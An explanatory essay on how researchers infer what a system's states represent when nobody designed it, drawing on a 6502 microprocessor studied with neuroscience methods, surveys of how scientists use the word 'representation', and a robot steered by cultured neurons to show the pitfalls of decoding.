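# Working out what a system represents when nobody designed it

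## What representing means and what a design supplies

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it. A map stands for a coastline, a number in a thermostat's memory stands for the temperature of a room, and on most accounts of the brain a pattern of firing neurons can stand for a face or a place. A thermostat's designers know what its states stand for because they decided it. Nobody decided this for a brain, a cell, a honeybee's dance or an artificial neural network whose internal states came from training. We have to infer what such a system represents from measurements, and it is not obvious that this can succeed or how we would know if it had.

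A vehicle is a physical state that represents something, such as ink, a voltage, or a burst of spikes. Its content is what it stands for. The mapping, or code, is the rule that pairs each vehicle with its content. In Morse code, three short pulses are a vehicle, the letter S is their content, and the printed table of pulses and letters gives the mapping. Morse works by convention, meaning that its makers and users agreed on the table. A specification is the designers' written record of which states of their system count as vehicles and what each one stands for.

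### Why correlation is not enough

Philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else in this area tend to agree that representation requires the possibility of error. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, use smoke and tree rings to distinguish carrying information from representing, following the philosopher Fred Dretske. Smoke correlates with fire, so an observer can learn about fires from it, but if the observer infers a fire from haze over a field where nothing burns, the mistake is the observer's. Tree rings likewise carry information about a tree's age and cannot misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a region and a person can call a dog a wolf.

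The requirement affects what one takes a state to stand for. Many animals flee when a dark shape expands in their field of view, an example that Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) discuss in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*. Suppose the neural activity behind the escape tracks the expanding shape very closely and tracks predators only loosely. If the activity represents an expanding shape, an animal that bolts from a falling leaf has made no error, since a dark shape did expand. If it represents danger, the animal has had a false alarm. The correlations are the same on both accounts, so they can't be why most people who study such behaviour assume that the activity represents danger.

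### One byte, four contents

The MOS 6502, an eight-bit microprocessor that went on sale in 1975, ran the Apple II and several other early home computers. Its circuits hold each bit as a high or a low voltage, and eight bits make a byte, such as 01000001.

The byte 01000001 is 64 plus 1, or 65, when read as an ordinary binary number. The processor also has a decimal mode, in which each half of the byte stands for one decimal digit. Since 0100 is 4 and 0001 is 1, the byte is 41 in that mode. Under ASCII, a character code that an American standards body first published in 1963, it is the capital letter A. If the processor fetches it as the next step of a program, it is an instruction. C64-Wiki's *EOR*, a reference page for programmers of the Commodore 64 home computer, lists 65 (41 in hexadecimal, or base sixteen) as the code for one form of exclusive-or, an operation that compares two bytes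 bit by bit and leaves a 1 wherever they differ.

The eight voltages are the same in all four cases, so measuring them more finely will not help anyone choose. The differences are in what surrounds the byte. Decimal mode depends on the decimal flag, a one-bit switch elsewhere on the chip that changes how the adder behaves. With the flag off, adding 9 to the byte gives 01001010, or 74. With the flag on, the result is 01010000, which as two decimal digits is 50. Whether the byte is an instruction depends on its position. The hexadecimal code 49 is another form of exclusive-or that operates on the number immediately after it, so in the sequence 49 41 the second byte is the number 65. If the two are swapped, 41 is the instruction and 49 helps to give an address. The letter A depends on nothing in the processor and appears only when a program sends the byte to a screen or printer whose makers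 followed ASCII.

In signed arithmetic, even the adder works identically under both readings. MOS Technology (1976), in the *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Programming Manual*, tells programmers that they can have negative numbers without altering the adder, "by merely changing the way the results are interpreted". The leftmost bit then stands for the sign. Add 127 and 2, and the adder produces 10000001. A programmer working with unsigned numbers reads this as 129, which is correct, but one working with signed numbers reads it as −127, which is wrong, and MOS Technology advises her to write a correction routine. The chip sets its overflow flag as a warning in both cases, though the first programmer can ignore it. Since the circuit works correctly both times, whether there is an error depends on how the programmer maps bits to numbers.

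So the designers' record, together with the program, supplies four things that the voltages do not:

- It fixes which physical states count. High and low voltages at set moments of the clock cycle do; the chip's temperature and the voltage's brief slide from low to high do not.
- It fixes the level of description. The bytes 00000001 and 00000010 can be the numbers 1 and 2, or the two halves of a single sixteen-bit number, 258. Someone looking at one transistor at a time would find neither.
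- It gives the content of each state, as in the four readings above.
- It defines a fault, as the signed programmer's −127 illustrates.

The chip's manual covers only part of this. The programmer decides whether 65 is a temperature or a player's score, and the answer may exist only in that person's notes. An investigator without a specification has to work out all four items together, because a wrong guess about the level (two bytes or one long number) invalidates every guess about content that depends on it. Neuroscientists have tried their own methods on this chip, where they could compare their results with the right answers.

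### What measurements can establish

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence that neuroscientists offer for representation into four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They illustrate these dimensions with a made-up experiment in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one while researchers record the participant's brain activity. The feature of interest, s, is ripeness, and r is a neural response that may represent it.

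Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Here H(s) is the entropy of s, which measures uncertainty about ripeness before looking at the brain, and I(s;r) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing r reduces that uncertainty. If half the apples are ripe, H(s) is one bit. If the response is strong for every ripe apple and weak for every unripe one, knowing r removes all the uncertainty and sensitivity is 1. If r is unrelated to ripeness, sensitivity is 0. In practice, researchers estimate sensitivity with a decoder, a statistical procedure that predicts s from r. A decoder can miss information in r, so its success sets a lower bound on sensitivity.

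Specificity divides the same mutual information by H(r), the variability of the response. Suppose the response also shifts with drowsiness, so that it has four equally common strengths, two for ripe apples and two for unripe. The response still identifies ripeness perfectly, so sensitivity stays at 1, but H(r) is now two bits, so specificity drops to one half. Invariance concerns the other features, which Pohl and colleagues group together as n. A response to ripeness is invariant to colour if colour makes no difference to it among equally ripe apples. The formula is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), where the bar means "given that s is known".

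Functionality is different because it concerns use. The brain has to draw on r for information about ripeness, for example when the participant decides whether to eat. Pohl and colleagues, in the 2024 preprint of the article, argue that recordings alone cannot establish this, since a response and a decision may occur together only because something else drives both. Intervention, or changing a state directly and observing what follows, provides stronger evidence. They cite an experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in a motion area of the visual cortex. The reported direction of motion shifted towards the one those neurons preferred.

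If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response that tracks only colour has a sensitivity of 1 to both ripeness and colour, so the data can't be used to tell which one it tracks. We cannot test whether the response still carries information about ripeness among apples of a single colour, because ripeness never varies within a colour and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Pohl and colleagues' remedy is to add a variety of apple that can be green even when ripe. If all four combinations of colour and ripeness are equally common, the colour detector's sensitivity to ripeness falls from 1 to 0. Its invariance to colour, which was undefined when equally ripe apples all had the same colour, becomes 0.

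The remedy works because somebody thought of colour. Pohl and colleagues concede that all their measures depend on which features the researchers include, and no measure can detect a feature they left out. Sensitivity is also a poor guide to where a representation is. Processing cannot add information about the outside world to a signal, so if everything the later visual areas receive about an object comes through the early ones, the early ones must carry at least as much information about what the object is. Judged by sensitivity alone, the eye would be the best representation of nearly everything one sees. Specificity and invariance distinguish the later areas from the early ones, and only evidence of use can tie any of them to behaviour.

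Pohl and colleagues do not offer the four dimensions as a theory of what representations are. Baker and colleagues come closer to one, with four criteria for neural activity that represents a feature. The activity must correspond with the feature, and that correspondence must help to cause behaviour related to the feature. The activity must do so exclusively, meaning that blocking it blocks the behaviour and no parallel pathway does the same job. It must also have a purpose, which determines when it counts as a misrepresentation. The exclusivity criterion looks too strict, because a computer that keeps a backup copy of a file has two representations of the same thing, and the second does not disqualify the first. The later journal version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), has three headings instead of the preprint's four.

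The criterion of purpose supplies the last item in the specification, the standard for a fault, which none of Pohl and colleagues' dimensions supplies. It is also the hardest to establish. The purpose seems fairly clear for a worm that steers by chemical gradients. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers make different assumptions about the purpose of the primary visual cortex. Some assume that it is to encode natural scenes sparsely, others that it is to help recognise objects, and others that it has to do with establishing certainty. These groups could share every recording and still disagree about what would count as an error by the cortex.

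### How researchers use the word

Favela and Machery surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers to test whether people who look for representations agree on what they are looking for. Respondents read short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain reacted to pictures of things such as faces. They then rated on a seven-point scale whether the activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

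An overwhelming majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. But when asked whether particular activity represented a particular face, the neuroscientists and psychologists on average chose "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two opposing camps. They were more comfortable saying that the activity "responds to", "processes" or "carries information about" the face.

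Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions to see what affected people's answers. Whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area made almost no difference. Telling respondents that the area reacted only to faces, rather than to both faces and houses, made psychologists more willing to speak of representation but had no clear effect on neuroscientists. Placing the area in a larger network that used its output had no detectable effect on respondents' willingness to use the word "represents". In the last scenario, an area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists declined to call this a misrepresentation, while philosophers were less reluctant to do so.

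Favela and Machery conclude, tentatively, that the concept is imprecise, perhaps too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs like smoke. The respondents' refusal to call one odd response an error may have been reasonable, since they had a record of activity but no account of what the area was for. The recruiting also leaned towards American universities, and the sample was too small to compare specialities within a discipline. Favela and Machery have since softened their view. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, they wrote a follow-up arguing that it may be fine for researchers to use the term in slightly different ways. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the looseness outright, arguing that scientists often do not know what they are looking for until they have found it. Others question how useful the concept is. Sprevak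 and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report that John Krakauer and William Ramsey think Pohl and colleagues overstate what positing neural representations explains and predicts.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

An investigator may end up with several candidate mappings for either of two reasons. One is underdetermination, where the evidence so far fits several mappings, although one of them may be correct. The red and green apples are an example, and a crate of a different variety resolves it. The other is indeterminacy, where no fact makes any one mapping correct. More evidence can't help in that case, so anyone who wants a single answer has to stipulate one.

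It is harder to say what the fleeing animal represents. Baker and colleagues describe the general problem as one in which some activity corresponds with a feature F and plays its part in behaviour, but corresponding with another feature G would usually have worked just as well. Something must make F the feature that the activity is supposed to track. They appeal to purpose, either a history of selection or a goal that the whole system pursues. Rival theories of content disagree, most famously over the frog, about whether a purpose is ever definite enough to fix the content as "danger" rather than "expanding dark shape". If it is not, and nothing else fixes the content, the content is indeterminate.

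The two situations can look exactly alike. A 6502 program might only add bytes and store the sums, without ever testing a flag. A complete record of every voltage on the chip would then fit the signed and unsigned readings of those bytes equally well. If the programmer is alive, someone can ask her which she meant. If she died and left no notes, the answer may never be recovered, but she did mean one or the other, so this is still underdetermination. If there was no programmer, and the same bytes landed in memory by accident when someone switched the machine on, the record would be identical but there would be no right answer.

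## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

A neuroscientist who concludes that a brain area represents faces has no record of the brain's design to check against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of their own field on the 6502, a microprocessor whose design is known. They studied a simulated 6502 as they would a laboratory animal, by analysing its wiring, damaging it and recording its activity, and then compared the results with the actual design.

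Jonas and Kording took the idea from Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who asked in 2002 whether his colleagues could fix a radio. In their retelling, Lazebnik's biologists take many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at close range, and note which damaged part goes with which fault. His test of understanding was whether someone could repair a broken radio. A radio is much simpler than a nervous system, so Jonas and Kording looked for something more complicated that engineers still understand completely.

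The simulation gives the voltage on every wire and the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. It ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds each, which stood in for an animal's behaviours. The recordings had no noise or gaps, and nobody has comparable data for a brain.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good answer would look like. The 6502 fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. Those parts include the registers, which hold one byte each, and an arithmetic unit that adds bytes. The arithmetic unit consists of logic gates, small circuits that combine bits, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this description, which computer science students learn as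 undergraduates.

### What each method found

Jonas and Kording had already analysed part of the chip's wiring in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). The chip physically has just one type of transistor, but their algorithm sorted the transistors into "types" by their location and connections, much as an anatomist might sort neurons. One type contained transistors that hold a bit from one moment to the next. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn high voltages into low ones and vice versa. A fourth controlled how three registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These groupings are real, but the original schematics were needed to work out what each group did.

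For the lesion experiment, they disabled every transistor in turn by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on. A game counted as broken if the chip never drew its first frame. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 cases all three games failed. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

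The chip's design includes no Donkey Kong transistors, though someone with similar results from a brain might well announce the discovery of Donkey Kong cells. The transistors belong to adders and other general-purpose circuits that any program can use. Presumably one game needed some operation before its first frame that the other two did not, and a fourth game would have produced a different list. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". A lesion is an intervention, so it does show that Donkey Kong fails to start when that transistor is stuck on. The mistake is to infer that the transistor's job has something to do with Donkey Kong.

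Neuroscientists also look for tuning, meaning a neuron fires more for some stimuli than for others. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel that Space Invaders had displayed. A small number of transistors showed strong tuning, and some had a single preferred brightness, like a textbook neuron in the visual cortex. But none of the five transistors they present is directly related to pixel brightness in the chip's design. Jonas and Kording suspect that brightness and transistor activity both change as the game moves from one stage to the next. The stage of the game would then play the same role as colour in the example of the red and green apples.

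Two further analyses gave results that closely resemble findings from brains. Most pairs of transistors had almost uncorrelated activity, but a model that treated all transistors as independent predicted the behavior of larger groups badly. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms that differed from place to place, with a spread of frequencies that some neuroscientists take as evidence that a brain is poised in a special "critical" state. In this 1970s microprocessor, the rhythms are by-products of running a program, so the pattern alone is poor evidence of anything special about brains.

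Granger causality worked somewhat better. One signal "Granger-causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's future better than the other's own past does alone. Jonas and Kording applied this to averaged activity from five regions of the chip. They correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits (one-bit flags such as overflow) and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong they also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Someone without the chip's design could not have told which findings were right. Jonas and Kording had also placed their recording sites over regions they knew to be functional units, whereas neuroscientists have less guidance about where to record in a brain.

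Jonas and Kording got their best result from dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few underlying patterns in the activity of many units. They put the activity of all the transistors over time into a large table, then searched for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product came as close to it as possible. Each transistor's activity is then approximated by a weighted sum of a few shared time courses. They used six time courses because that number gave the results that were easiest to interpret. One followed the chip's clock, the regular pulse that times every step, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the read-write signal, which marks whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

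All three signals matter in the design, so the method recovered something true. But Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the six time courses with 25 signals whose names and purposes they already knew. Someone who knew nothing about computers would have had only six unlabelled curves. The read-write signal shows that a byte is moving, but not what the byte is. None of the methods established even that eight particular wires belong together as a byte, let alone whether 01000001 was a number, a letter or an instruction.

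### Whether the test was fair

Benster calls the article controversial in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary published by Stanford's neuroscience institute. Jonas and Kording themselves raise the obvious objection that a chip is not a brain, and they advise scepticism about generalising from one to the other. Neurons are analogue and slow, they work in parallel to a far greater extent, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study, because it is small and deterministic, it has one kind of component, and the experimenters could do anything they liked to it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains.

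That reply works better for some methods than for others. Averaging over a region is sensible if neighbouring cells do similar jobs, which may be truer of cortex than of a chip. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) reasonably suggests that the test system need not work like a brain, as long as its data satisfy the method's assumptions. She prefers trained artificial networks, whose units resemble neurons a little more than transistors do. She also sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how the test system works, because people who know the answer can steer a method towards it without noticing. Choosing six time courses because they were the easiest to interpret carries this risk. Without a known answer, researchers have to check a method's account of a network by testing whether it predicts what happens when they alter the network.

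Another objection is that nobody played the games. The chip only started them up, because the simulator was too slow for play and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. Jonas and Kording answer that a joystick and a few switches would have added little, and they compare their set-up to the simple reaching tasks common in research on movement. They concede that the range of activity was narrow, so the data missed much of what the chip can do. They also say the lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled which code the chip was running at each moment, but they did not write simpler programs for it because biologists cannot control an animal that way.

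This objection seems stronger than Jonas and Kording allow. A neuroscientist can't program a monkey, but she chooses what it sees. If she suspected that the stage of a task explained a neuron's tuning to brightness, she would hold the stage fixed and vary the brightness. The study did less of this with the 6502 than experimenters would with an ordinary laboratory animal. So it is better evidence against collecting huge recordings and hoping that analysis will make sense of them than against neuroscience as its better experimenters practise it. Jonas and Kording did set out to challenge the belief that neuroscience mainly needs more data, and they describe what they tested as the "naïve use" of its methods.

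Jonas and Kording also left the standard for success somewhat vague. They wanted a "satisfying understanding" of the processor. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to them, proposes that reverse engineering a circuit means summarising its computation faithfully and economically. The statement "The adder sums two bytes and stores the result in the accumulator" meets both requirements, whereas a complete record of the 3,510 transistors is faithful but not economical.

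Newer methods have improved on one of the original results. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the same chip and games to ask which transistors influence which. The chip's wiring diagram shows connections but not the direction of influence, so they established the correct answers by intervention. They forced one transistor at a time to a new value and compared every other transistor with an undisturbed run over the next half-cycle of the clock. In symbols, transistor i is a cause of transistor j at that moment if

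E|x_j(after changing i) − x_j(undisturbed)| > 0

where x_j is the sequence of states of transistor j and E is the average over the half-cycle. Causes turned out to be rare. In one early stretch of running time, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs qualified.

Wang and Kording then trained a neural network on recordings from half of the transistors, labelled with these answers, and used it to find the causes in the other half from recordings alone. It did significantly better than Granger causality and other standard methods. The chip has since become a recognised benchmark for this kind of problem, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists it among its datasets. But the procedure needs the right answers for half of the system, so using it on a brain would first require a large collection of perturbed neurons with known effects, preferably from a very similar brain. Even a perfect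 map of influences wouldn't show what information they carry, since the network can find that one transistor drives another without finding that both belong to an adder.

Finally, critics can object that the study tested no hypothesis. A scientist who suspected that the chip contained an adder could have looked for one by controlling the inputs to part of the circuit and checking whether the outputs were their sums. Jonas and Kording agree that testing the right structure would be fairly easy, but they say the difficulty is thinking of it, because the number of possible models of a brain is enormous. Someone may eventually guess how the brain works if it is simple, but guessing may never succeed if it isn't.

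### Engineers who already knew the parts

Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the 6502 that came from a group called Visual6502, which had worked out the chip's circuit from physical specimens. The group dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid and took 72 overlapping photographs of the silicon through light microscopes. With software and a good deal of manual labelling, they traced the layers of metal and silicon and located the 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting model was accurate enough to run commercial games.

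The chip has another 1,018 transistors of a different kind, called pull-ups, that did not appear in the photographs. A pull-up holds a wire at high voltage unless something else pulls it low. The manufacturing step that distinguishes these transistors left no trace in the images, so the group inferred them from the layout of the circuit. They knew that a logic gate needs something to supply its high voltage, so there had to be a pull-up even where the images did not show one. Someone who didn't know how logic gates work would have had no reason to add the pull-ups from the same 72 images.

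Gardner (2022), in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, makes a similar point about electronics in general. Engineers can often work out a circuit from voltage recordings because they know the components and the few principles that govern them. Neuroscientists recognise a few comparable operations, such as adding up weighted inputs or letting the strongest signal suppress the rest, but they can't yet say what most neural circuits compute. Gardner hopes that evolution has reused a small set of standard circuits, and when he put the idea to the audience at a 2019 symposium, 90 per cent voted in favour. If they are right, neuroscientists could one day list those circuits and use them as engineers use known components. Gardner admits that the evidence is insufficient and that brains may turn out to be collections of one-off solutions.

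*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint, argues that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that more data would not have supplied one. This is nearly right, but Jonas and Kording did have such a theory, because they had the chip's design. They kept most of it for checking the results. They used a little to choose recording sites and name the signals, but the methods still fell short.

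An investigator without the design may be in a worse position still, because she may never have met the concept she needs. Suppose she has a working computer from an alien civilisation and can watch its memory but can't use its keyboard or read its programs. Unknown to her, it keeps its records in what human programmers call a hash table, which computes each item's storage position from the item itself, so that a program can go straight to it instead of searching.

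In a simplified version, the program adds up the positions of a name's letters in the alphabet and uses the last digit of the total as the slot number. Ada adds up to 6 and goes into slot 6. Eve adds up to 32 and goes into slot 2. Lee adds up to 22, but slot 2 is occupied, so it goes into slot 3. If Lee had been added before Eve, Lee would be in slot 2 and Eve in slot 3. Many real programs also mix in a random number when they start, which changes the layout on every run.

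The investigator sees items land in scattered places, differently each time. An expert who knows about hash tables might recognise one from this, but someone who doesn't could collect correlations for years. She might even train a model to predict the next state of the memory from the current one, and it might predict very well without her realising that a record's content determines its address. She might do better to set the alien machine aside for a while and try to write a useful program of her own. Sooner or later she would need to find things quickly in a long list, and could invent the hash table herself. Human engineers already have this advantage with the 6502, because they have built many machines like it. The equivalent for brains would be to build systems that solve similar problems and hope that they arrive at similar solutions, though they might not.

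### Porcelain, mainframes and things nobody engineered

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that the whole comparison with engineering is a mistake. Reverse engineering originally meant extracting know-how from something people made. They say that it comes in two incompatible forms, that cognitive scientists mix them up, and that neither is suited to studying a mind.

One form applies to substances such as porcelain. European potters had Chinese porcelain and wanted to find ingredients and a method that would reproduce all its relevant properties. Even 50 candidate ingredients allow more than a quadrillion combinations, without counting the different ways to fire them. But progress is easy to measure. A potter can compare the whiteness and translucency of her product with the original's. Each match makes it more likely that she has the right substance, and a near miss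 may need only a small change to the recipe. Florence produced an imitation in about 1575, and an alchemist in Saxony made true porcelain in 1708. A few years later, a Jesuit missionary sent detailed accounts of the Chinese method home to France.

The other form applies to computers. In 1967 the Soviet Union invited its allies to join in cloning IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes that had gone on sale two years earlier, and the first clone was ready by 1971. Here success meant equivalent function: the clone c had to run every program P that the target t could run and give the same output for every input i, so that

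c(P, i) = t(P, i)

The clones' internal parts did not need to match those of the original machines. According to an American intelligence report quoted by Guest and colleagues, one clone had an instruction logic that did not seem to come from any Western machine. In this form of reverse engineering, similarity between parts does not show whether two machines do the same thing. Two laptops of the same model can display unrelated pictures, and two very different computers can play the same film. Near misses are also less helpful, because a program's failure to run on the clone may not show which part to change.

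Guest and colleagues accuse cognitive scientists of saying that the mind is a computer and then judging their models by correlation with brain data, as if they were matching porcelain. They also stress that espionage helped both historical efforts. The cloners had access to documents that set out IBM's machine instructions and character codes, which made up a large part of the specification. A brain has no plans to steal. Guest and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to literally reverse engineer something that nobody engineered.

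If reverse engineering means recovering a maker's know-how, then a brain, which has no maker, can't be reverse engineered by definition. But people might still be able to find out what its states stand for. One supporting argument is that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of computers, whether the two are equivalent. This is a theorem, but particular pairs can be easy to compare. For example, if two circuits each add a pair of bytes and keep no memory of earlier sums, anyone can test both on all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

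The two forms are also less incompatible than Guest and colleagues suggest. Someone who only wants a machine that runs IBM's software can ignore the original's insides, but someone who wants to know what a state in this particular machine stands for has to study them. The Visual6502 group matched their model's properties to the chip's, wire by wire, and then checked the model by running programs on it. Guest and colleagues quote a specialist who wrote in 1979 that nobody had copied a major computer system down to its circuit components. The group did roughly that for the 6502, though it is far smaller than a mainframe.

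Guest and colleagues' argument does show that success in reconstructing chips and cloning mainframes is no reason to expect the same approach to work on a brain. People who do this work succeed because they know what the parts are for and can often consult the makers' documents. Guest and colleagues accept that scientists can study minds by building theories and models, which is how people usually study things that nobody designed. Biologists had worked out the whole genetic code by the late 1960s, although nobody designed it.

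## A robot steered by living neurons

Most of the methods Jonas and Kording tried on the 6502 failed to find its codes. A method can also go wrong by finding a code that fits the data very well when the system uses a different one. *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (Marom, Meir and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates this with a small robot. Living neurons respond to the robot's surroundings, but a program the researchers wrote reads those responses and steers the robot, so they know which code it uses.

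### How the robot steers

The robot is a Lego vehicle with two ultrasonic sensors that detect obstacles, and the neurons that steer it stay in a dish. *Order-Based Representation in Random Networks of Cortical Neurons* (Shahaf, Eytan and colleagues, 2008) describes growing cortical neurons from newborn rats for two to three weeks on a plate with 60 electrodes. A typical culture has about 300,000 neurons, which connect to one another without anyone planning the wiring.

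Every five seconds the robot samples its sensors, and each sensor's signal stimulates the culture at a different site. Activity then spreads through the network. The program records the order in which eight selected neurons first fire, ignoring the exact times. All eight respond to both sensors, so the program can't determine which side the nearest obstacle is on from which neurons are active. It uses their firing order instead, then sends a command to the motor on one of the wheels.

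The order in which neurons first spike is useful because the spike times are unreliable. Shahaf and colleagues found that the delay before a neuron's first spike could drift by 100 milliseconds or more, even with the same stimulus. The order was much steadier, probably because activity has to pass through certain groups of neurons before it can reach others.

The order still varies a little, so the program measures how similar two orders are by their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. In an example from Shahaf and colleagues, each letter stands for a neuron and one response is the word cgbdhefa. Turning this into cagbdhief takes three edits, which are inserting an a after the c, inserting an i after the h, and deleting the a at the end.

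Marom and colleagues report that the robot avoided every obstacle for 1,500 seconds, without any learning. Its culture presumably gave responses that were easy to tell apart, which not all cultures do. When Shahaf and colleagues used edit distance to classify responses by which of two sites had been stimulated, accuracy across nine cultures ranged from 0.6 to 0.98, with a median of 0.72.

### A decoder that finds another code

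Marom and colleagues then imagine a neurophysiologist who has the recordings but has not seen the program. She suspects that the network represents obstacles by its overall firing rate. For each response, she pools the spikes from about 60 neurons, ignoring which neuron fired each one, and counts them in five-millisecond steps over a tenth of a second, which gives 20 numbers. She trains a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary between two classes, on 80 per cent of the responses and tests it on the rest. It classifies them as left or right with an accuracy of about 0.9.

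The program never adds up the spikes, and it would steer exactly the same way if it received nothing from the other 50 or so neurons. Most researchers would still be pleased with how well the firing rate predicts the side. If left and right are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about the side, and a decoder with a 10 per cent error rate leaves at most 0.47 bits. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the firing rate has a sensitivity of at least 0.53. It also predicts the robot's turns about 90 per cent of the time, since the robot always turns the correct way.

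Marom and colleagues call the two codes completely orthogonal. A recording is a list of spikes, each with a neuron's label and a time. Once the list is sorted by time, the order code needs only the labels and the rate code needs only the times. They add that the codes are uninformative about each other. That is true of the definitions, but in these recordings both codes vary with the side of the obstacle, so either one can help to predict the other.

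A decoder shows that an observer can get information from a system's activity. Whether the system uses that information depends on its consumer, the part of the system (or the other organism) that uses a vehicle to guide what it does. The robot's consumer is the steering program, which anyone can read. Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, complain that theories of representation in the brain often leave it wholly unclear who or what is meant to read the representations. Without the steering program, the culture's consumer is unclear too. Bauermeister, Keren and Braun (2020), in *Unstructured network topology begets order-based representation by privileged neurons*, note that groups of neurons fire in repeatable orders in dishes and living brains, and that nobody understands what function this has, if any.

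The exact delay of each neuron's first spike is a third code in the same kind of culture. When Shahaf and colleagues trained a support vector machine on these delays, its median accuracy was 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the order alone. But *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks*, a later review of this work, rules out exact delays as a basis for representation because they fluctuate widely. If that is right, the classifier used information that a brain could not rely on.

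### Exchanging the neurons' labels

An intervention could separate these codes. The example below is hypothetical, with invented numbers, and Marom and colleagues did not run it. Suppose the program reads just three neurons, A, B and C, and each fires once. The program treats the order ABC as a sign of an obstacle on the left and CBA as a sign of one on the right.

| Situation | A fires at | B fires at | C fires at | Order | Times without labels |
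|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left | 12 ms | 20 ms | 31 ms | ABC | 12, 20, 31 |
| Obstacle on the right | 40 ms | 18 ms | 15 ms | CBA | 15, 18, 40 |
| Left, with labels A and C exchanged | 31 ms | 20 ms | 12 ms | CBA | 12, 20, 31 |
| Left, with the spikes retimed | 15 ms | 18 ms | 40 ms | ABC | 15, 18, 40 |

If someone swaps the labels A and C before the spikes reach the program, the spike times don't change, so the firing rate still indicates an obstacle on the left, but the order becomes CBA. A robot that uses the rate will still avoid the obstacle, while one that uses the order will drive into it.

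Retiming the spikes instead changes the rate to match an obstacle on the right but keeps the order ABC, so the real robot would still steer correctly. It also separates the order from the exact delays, because it changes only the delays, whereas exchanging the labels changes both. With eight neurons, a random exchange of labels would probably produce an order unlike either of the usual ones, and the robot would steer erratically.

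In the robot, an experimenter can exchange two labels by changing two connections between the electrodes and the program. Neurons in a brain have no labels. For the rest of the brain, A and C differ in where their signals go, so to do the equivalent, the experimenter would have to make each neuron fire when the other would have fired.

### The case for decoding, and what is wrong with it

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that neuroscientists often reason like the imagined neurophysiologist. They use the name "decoder's dictum" for the rule that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. Their examples come mostly from fMRI, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Researchers train a classifier to predict, from the pattern across many voxels, what a participant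 was looking at.

They also reconstruct the best defence of the dictum. If the brain uses a code, some part of the brain must be able to read it. A neuron receives many signals, gives each a different weight, and adds them up. A linear classifier does much the same, so if it can read some information, a single neuron receiving the same signals could probably read it too. The information is then in a format the brain can use, rather than just present somewhere in the activity. Researchers who reason like this avoid non-linear classifiers because they can combine signals in more complicated ways.

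It doesn't help a defender much to dismiss the robot on the grounds that the neurophysiologist's classifier was non-linear. The overall firing rate is about the simplest sum there is, and a neuron could easily compute it, but the robot's program doesn't compute it.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy too, meaning they use any difference between two conditions. In the primary visual cortex, neurons that prefer a particular edge orientation form columns, and a set of columns covering all orientations takes up about two millimetres in humans. That is smaller than a typical voxel, so the scanner should blur the orientations together, but classifiers can still decode orientation from the scans. Researchers have suggested that the voxels sample the columns slightly unevenly, that the cortex's map of the visual field has a bias, or that the edges of the stimuli produce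 their own pattern. Although researchers know that this area represents orientation, they still can't say what the classifier is using.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a related simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Someone who did this with the 6502 while its decimal flag was off might conclude that the chip was storing decimal digits.

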